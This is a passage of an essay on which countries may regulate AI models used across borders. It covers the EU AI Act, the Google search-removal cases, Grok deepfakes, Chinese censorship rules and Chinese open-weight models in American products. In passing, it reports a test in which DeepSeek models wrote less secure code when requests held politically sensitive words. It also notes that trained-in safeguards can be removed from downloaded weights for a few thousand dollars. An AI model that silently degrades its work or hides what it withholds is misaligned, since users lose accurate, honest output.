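| India | The deploying company | It may regulate companies based there | Fine the company or close it |
| Singapore | The server | It may control machines on its territory | Order the data centre to stop |
| United States | The developer | It may regulate its own companies, including their foreign business | Order the developer to retrain the model or withdraw it |
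| France | The person harmed | It may protect people who live there | Very little, unless one of the companies does business in the European Union |

The countries' power doesn't match what they have at stake. The United States could stop every such request with one order. Its Commerce Department showed this in June 2026, when an order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Nobody in the United States asked for the picture or suffers from it. The victim is in France, so French voters have a good claim to decide whether anyone may make such pictures of people in France. But France has the least control over the companies, and it can act only through extraterritorial reach, the application of one country's law to conduct, companies or people outside its borders.

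### The European Union's rule on outputs

France shares its main AI law with the rest of the EU. Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, a company that sells an AI system in the Union must follow the Act wherever the company is based. The Act also applies to companies with no presence in Europe "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". According to *Recital 22*, in the Act's preamble, this rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the law by outsourcing. Without it, a European firm could send data about Europeans to a contractor abroad for analysis by an AI system and use the results, and the Act would not apply because nobody had sold or run the system in the Union.

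The rule fits that example well and the picture from Toronto less well. If the man emails the picture to the colleague's employer in Lyon, that probably counts as use in the Union, and the Act's new ban on nudification apps could apply. If he shows it only to friends in Toronto, he has still wronged her, but the output never reached Europe. If he posts it on a Canadian website and somebody in Marseille finds it, the answer may depend on the Act's wording. The preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the article says only "used". *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) describes this difference as material. A preamble can't overrule an article, so intention probably isn't required. But a court may be reluctant to read the article literally, because then any stranger could bring a foreign developer under European law by carrying an output across the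 border.

This rule is fairly modest for an extraterritorial one. It resembles a safety standard for imported toys, which foreign factories must meet only for the toys they send to Europe. Its practical effect can be wider, because a developer may find it cheaper to build one product that meets European rules and sell it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Through it, rules made by 27 other countries can shape the product a Brazilian uses, although the EU never claimed authority over Brazil.

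The rule also does not cover the uses in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Act exempts military and national security work, even when armies and intelligence services use the output of foreign systems inside the Union. French voters therefore have no say through the Act over an American intelligence agency that analyses their messages.

### Two courts and two worldwide orders

A country can also order a company to change its service for everyone in the world. Two leading cases on such orders involved Google's search engine.

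Equustek, a technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of using its trade secrets to make a competing device. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and kept selling the device online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from search results, but only on google.ca. Datalink moved the material to new pages, and most of its customers were outside Canada. A judge therefore ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in *Google v. Equustek* (2017).

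The majority reasoned that a court with authority over a company can control its conduct anywhere if the order would not work otherwise. Google objected that the order might force it to break another country's law. The court called this "theoretical", since Google had accepted that most countries would probably regard selling pirated products as wrong. If a real conflict arose, Google could ask the Canadian courts to change the order.

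*Google v CNIL* (2019), a judgment of the EU's highest court, concerned the European right to have search engines remove some links that appear when somebody searches for your name. The French data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for removing such links only from the European versions of its search engine, rather than from every version. The court sided with Google. It accepted that a link people can see abroad may harm someone in Europe, and that the EU's legislature could require worldwide removal, but it found no sign that the legislature had chosen to. It noted that many countries don't recognise this right, and that the balance between privacy and freedom of information "is likely to vary significantly around the world". Google still had to remove the links across the EU and at least seriously discourage people there from getting round the removal.

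The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. Neither thought worldwide orders were always wrong, and the CJEU said that European law does not prohibit them, so a national authority may still issue one after weighing the rights involved. The Canadian court was enforcing a rule that nearly every country shares, while the European court was dealing with a right that many countries reject and wanted an elected legislature to decide before a court imposed it on them. Having a legislature decide first is better for anyone who cares about mandates, though a vote in the European Parliament would still not make a worldwide order democratic for an American who wants to see the link.

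*Internet Extraterritoriality*, a law journal note, argues that *Equustek* was wrongly decided and that countries should not be able to issue global injunctions because of the precedent they set. A monarchy that forbids insults to its king, for example, could cite Canada's order to justify suppressing such insults worldwide. But a complete ban on global injunctions would have left Equustek with no remedy against a seller that had deliberately put itself out of reach.

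Google challenged the order in California, where a federal judge held in 2017 that it was unenforceable in the United States because American law protects search engines from liability for what other people publish. Google took this ruling back to British Columbia, where a judge refused in 2018 to lift the order. American law allowed Google to list Datalink's websites but did not require it to, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law.

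Confining a restriction on an AI model to one country is harder than hiding a link in one country. A developer can apply a filter only to requests from France, but a restriction trained into the model applies to everyone who uses that model. An order to retrain the model therefore has worldwide effect unless the developer pays to maintain a separate version.

### Four rules for a developer

A developer with customers in a hundred countries needs a policy for conflicting laws. It could follow each country's law for users in that country. It could apply the strictest country's rule to everyone. It could obey its home state's law and leave any market where that causes legal conflicts. Or it could follow local law except where doing so would violate a minimum standard of human rights.

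| Rule | Democratic ban on sexualised deepfakes | Authoritarian censorship order | Home-state demand to lift a limit that protects people abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local law for local users | Stops users where the ban applies, but not users elsewhere who target people there | Censorship for users in that country | The limit goes, because the user is the home state |
| Strictest rule everywhere | Protects everyone, but can bring in much wider bans | Censorship for everyone | The limit stays, and most foreign intelligence work stops |
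| Home state | Depends on the home state's own law | No censorship, unless the censor is the home state | The limit goes |
| Human rights floor | Probably a ban everywhere | Refusal, perhaps at the cost of the market | Depends on whether the use violates human rights |

**Sexualised deepfakes.** In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the model developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia the next day. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on January 12, and the European Commission did the same two weeks later. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. It also said it would stop people from generating such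 pictures in countries where they were illegal.

X had combined a worldwide rule with local law, but the local part depends on where the user is, while the harm falls on the person in the picture. A man in a country with no ban can still make a picture of a woman in a country that has one, and the company can't tell from a photograph where she lives. To protect people in France fully, a developer has to refuse these requests from everybody, much as Google had to hide Datalink's websites from everybody.

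Following the strictest rule works well for sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, since hardly anyone has a serious interest in making them. But the strictest law may forbid much more. Indonesia's 2008 pornography law also covers much of the material that consenting adults make for one another, which French and Brazilian voters allow. A developer that always adopts the strictest rule will refuse a great many things. Suppose that each of 100 countries independently has a 2% chance of banning some harmless subject. The chance that at least one of them bans it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

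An American developer that looked only to its own country's law would find less guidance than it might expect. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act mainly covers publication, so it wouldn't clearly prohibit using a model to make the images. The minimum standards set by human rights treaties give more guidance here, because they protect privacy and reputation, and nearly every country has accepted special protection for children.

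**Censorship orders.** China's rules of August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". According to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, developers reportedly have to show compliance by preparing 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers get models to refuse these prompts with the same methods they use to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb.

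American developers mostly avoid the problem in China because they generally don't offer their models there. But Ball and Hackemann mention government pressure on AI models, or attempts to build politically aligned ones, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. A developer that followed local law would censor its models only for users in the country that gave the order, if that were technically possible. Censorship can also spread without an order. Ball and Hackemann cite research finding that Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available for training.

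Applying the strictest country's rule everywhere gives its worst result here, because the harshest censor would set the rules for everyone. It may even be impossible for a model to comply without refusing to answer, as when one country forbids it to call a massacre a genocide and another forbids it to deny that it was one.

A developer that treats human rights as a minimum standard would refuse the order and might lose the market, as Google largely did in China. From 2006 Google ran a censored Chinese search engine that told users when it had removed results. In 2010 it stopped censoring, moved the service to Hong Kong and soon lost most of its Chinese users to Baidu, which also censored results. Google was no longer withholding information from people in China, but they did not get freer information as a result.

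A company that obeyed censorship orders only from elected governments would still have to censor, because elected governments censor too. It would also have to judge how democratic each government is, which is hard when many countries hold real elections while the government controls most of the television stations. In Christiano's view, the content of the order matters more than this judgment, because even a fairly elected legislature loses its authority when it clearly violates basic liberal rights. A developer that took this view could refuse to hide evidence of police killings without first deciding whether the government that asked was democratic enough.

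**Limits that protect people abroad.** Suppose a developer forbids using its model for mass surveillance of allied populations, and its home government demands an exception. Local law does not protect the people under surveillance, because the user is an intelligence agency in the developer's home country, where the law allows it. A developer that defers to its home government will also grant the exception.

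The strictest rule, obeying the laws of every country, would keep the limit but prohibit far too much. Nearly every country makes it a crime for foreigners to spy on it, so a developer that followed this rule could not support any foreign intelligence work, including efforts to find out whether a neighbour was about to invade.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. The US government has long maintained that its duties under the treaty don't extend to people outside its territory, but UN human rights bodies disagree. On their reading, bulk surveillance of a friendly country's population would probably fall below the human rights floor. No treaty requires a person to approve each strike, so a weapon that selects its own targets might meet the floor if it can tell civilians from fighters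 as well as the laws of war require. Anthropic's two restrictions did nearly the reverse for people abroad, since the company objected to the weapon and permitted the foreign intelligence work. Anthropic's doubts about Claude's reliability would still count against using Claude in such a weapon.

### Chinese models in American companies

Most of the argument so far has concerned American models and foreigners, but Americans also use foreign models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released a report on American companies building products on Chinese models with downloadable weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) write that adopting such a model also brings in the influence, priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that increasingly "those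 developers answer to Beijing".

The report's main examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. An assistant built with them handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the report says the companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* already calls such models "unavoidable" in global competition.

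Users often can't tell where a model comes from. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere released Composer 2 and disclosed only later that the model was built on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. An American programmer could therefore have used a system developed under Chinese law without having chosen one.

In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that American developers may be "unwittingly laundering Chinese government information controls". The concern has some basis. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen, which has been downloaded more than 3 billion times, does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The letter also cites a test by the security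 company CrowdStrike, in which politically sensitive words in a request made DeepSeek's models more likely to write insecure code. If that holds for other Chinese models, censorship could affect work unrelated to politics.

How much this matters depends on the use. A guest who wants a refund is unlikely to ask Airbnb's assistant about Hong Kong. A pupil whose history tutor runs on Qwen is much more exposed, particularly if the tutor avoids a subject without saying so.

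American companies have more control over these models than the phrase "answer to Beijing" suggests. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that whoever holds a model's weights can use it on their own terms, because the vendor can't withdraw it. This is true of contract terms and of filters that run on the vendor's machines. Restrictions trained into the model come with the download, but the new owner can try to train them out. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to discuss subjects that China censors. The chairmen worry about this freedom because anybody can also remove the safeguards against hacking. With one recent model, that can be done for a few thousand dollars.

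The chairmen's complaint about influence is still fair, and people elsewhere can make much the same complaint about American models. A Brazilian company that builds on Claude imports choices that Anthropic made in San Francisco under American law. Brazilians can't vote for Congress, just as Americans have no say in China's government. China's rules have a further defect, because Chinese citizens can't vote out the people who made them either. An official who thinks it dangerous for Americans to depend on a model shaped by a foreign state should understand why other governments don't want to depend on the United States.

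Washington's treatment of Anthropic has given other countries more reason to worry about depending on American technology. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls this treatment "a hammer blow" to confidence in American technology, and notes that many countries already felt too dependent on it. The June order on foreign nationals can only have added to that worry.

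The chairmen mostly propose remedies that any country could adopt. According to Smalley, they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, make companies list the AI components in their products, and build competitive American models. None of this requires Alibaba to change. A government that buys elsewhere controls its own dependence without imposing its choice on the public in other countries, so this is the easiest kind of override to recommend to everyone.

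### Can every elected government claim the same model?

Hegseth and Michael argued that a developer should do what an elected government asks. As a principle, this can't apply only to the United States, since Denmark and Brazil also have elected governments.

Suppose American law permits intelligence agencies to analyse the movements of everyone in Denmark, and the Danish parliament then forbids any developer that does business in Denmark to sell AI for this purpose. Both legislatures were fairly elected. Anthropic can obey both by declining the American work, because American law permits the analysis but does not require it. The judge in British Columbia used the same reasoning about Google. A conflict arises only if Congress orders Anthropic to supply the system, or if the Pentagon insists on an all-lawful-uses clause, which would require Anthropic to allow every use the law permits.

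Much of the apparent conflict between elected governments therefore disappears if developers obey prohibitions and valid commands but don't treat a permission as a command. The demand that developers allow all lawful uses depends on treating permissions as commands.

Suppose that every democracy gets its own all-lawful-uses clause. The clauses would not contradict one another, since Anthropic could sell the same model to the American agency for use on Danes and to the Danish agency for use on Americans. But each government would gain a power over foreigners, so each public would lose some protection against foreign governments. Voters in both countries might well prefer that neither agency had the system. Each government could say that its own voters had authorised its contract, even though no voter had been given a chance to choose the combined result.

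A narrower principle is that developers should obey their home government if it is elected. This has a reasonable basis, because the home state protects the company and that state's voters can regulate it. The principle is also consistent, since Anthropic would follow the US government and Mistral would follow the French government. But only a few countries have leading developers, so most of the world's voters elect governments that no leading developer would have to obey. A Kenyan who used both Claude and Mistral's model would be subject to the decisions of two foreign electorates.

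*AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) argues that requiring companies to permit all lawful uses in the United States weakens their ability to resist demands in countries where abuses are more likely. An American official could answer that dictators have no mandate and that companies may refuse them. That answer is sound in principle, but a company's ability to refuse also depends on its habits and contracts. A developer that has removed its ban on mass surveillance for one government will find it harder to refuse the next on the grounds that it never makes exceptions.

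### A human rights standard for companies

Allison-Hope and Levine would replace "all lawful use" with international human rights standards, which they want companies to apply through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, drafted these 31 principles for the United Nations, and its Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and both must help provide remedies for people whose rights are harmed.

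For a company, this means finding out in advance how its business might harm people, preventing or reducing the harm, and explaining what it did. The responsibility applies even where national law is weaker. When a law conflicts with human rights, companies should "seek ways to honor the principles" behind those rights. If they can't do so fully, they should respect the rights as far as circumstances allow and be able to show their efforts. A developer under a censorship order might therefore stay in the country, contest the order in court, censor only what the law strictly requires, and tell users when it withholds an answer. If an order would make the company contribute to torture or killings, even partial compliance would hardly be acceptable.

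The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly. They don't require companies to ignore national law. Because they set only a minimum standard for human rights, they leave most policy to governments, including whether a city should use AI to time its traffic lights.

The democratic objection is that no electorate chose this standard. The Human Rights Council has 47 member states, and in 2011 they included China, Cuba, Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States. Voters can't replace the Council, and few of them have heard of the Guiding Principles. If Anthropic refused an order from Congress because of a document that diplomats in Geneva had approved, Hegseth's complaint about unelected people would still apply, and the chain of delegation between voters and decision-makers would be longer.

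One reply is that elected governments accepted many of the underlying rights. Two-thirds of the US senators present had to consent to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights before the United States could ratify it. Ball and Hackemann use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to decide when censorship counts as misuse of a model, and point out that virtually all states are formally committed to it. But the Senate attached conditions to the Covenant, so a company that read the treaty more broadly than its own government does would be adding something the senators never approved.

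Another reply is that voters need some of these rights, such as free speech, to withdraw a mandate, so a developer that refuses to help silence the opposition does not need a second electorate's approval. This argument is strong, but it covers only part of human rights law and works better for political speech than for weapon design.

The larger difficulty is interpreting the treaties, which protect both privacy and free expression without specifying exactly how to balance them. That is why the European court refused to assume that Europe's balance suited everyone. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies differ about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. A company that applies the floor has to settle some of these questions, and one with strong opinions could find support for most of them in the treaties. The floor is most defensible when a developer keeps it to clear violations,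 cites a published source for each refusal and lets an outside body review the decision. Even then, it gives the company a reason to refuse its own help but no authority to stop a government from getting the help elsewhere.

### Treaties and leaders' agreements

Governments could relieve developers of some of these choices by agreeing on common limits. If two countries ban the same use, a developer that works in both no longer has to choose between them. Chatham House notes that binding treaties govern nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. But the convention excludes national defence and doesn't require states to apply it when they protect their national security interests, so it would not have settled the dispute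 between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The United States and China may have reached an agreement closer to the subject of that dispute. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The two countries already had a narrower but firmer understanding from 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the statement.

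If Bessent's account is accurate, the President accepted in November a limit like the one Anthropic had refused to drop in February. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that one switches the system on in the morning and reviews the results at night. Without a text, nobody can tell which the leaders meant, and neither Congress nor a developer can hold them to it.

An understanding between leaders is also a poor source of a shared mandate. Trump can at least claim the broad authority that any elected president has in foreign policy, though his voters had not considered this question. Xi never faced a free national election. The understanding might prevent a catastrophe, which would be reason enough to welcome it, but it can't show that the Chinese public consented. Neither leader spoke for the people of Taiwan or the Philippines, who may have more to fear from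 autonomous weapons in a war between the United States and China than most Americans do.

A treaty would have a stronger democratic mandate in the United States, because two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve a published text. Other countries could join after debates in their own parliaments, and later governments could leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared Russia. People who think mines are always wrong will regret this, but it shows that a treaty can let voters in each country take back their consent. They never had that power over the terms of a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon.
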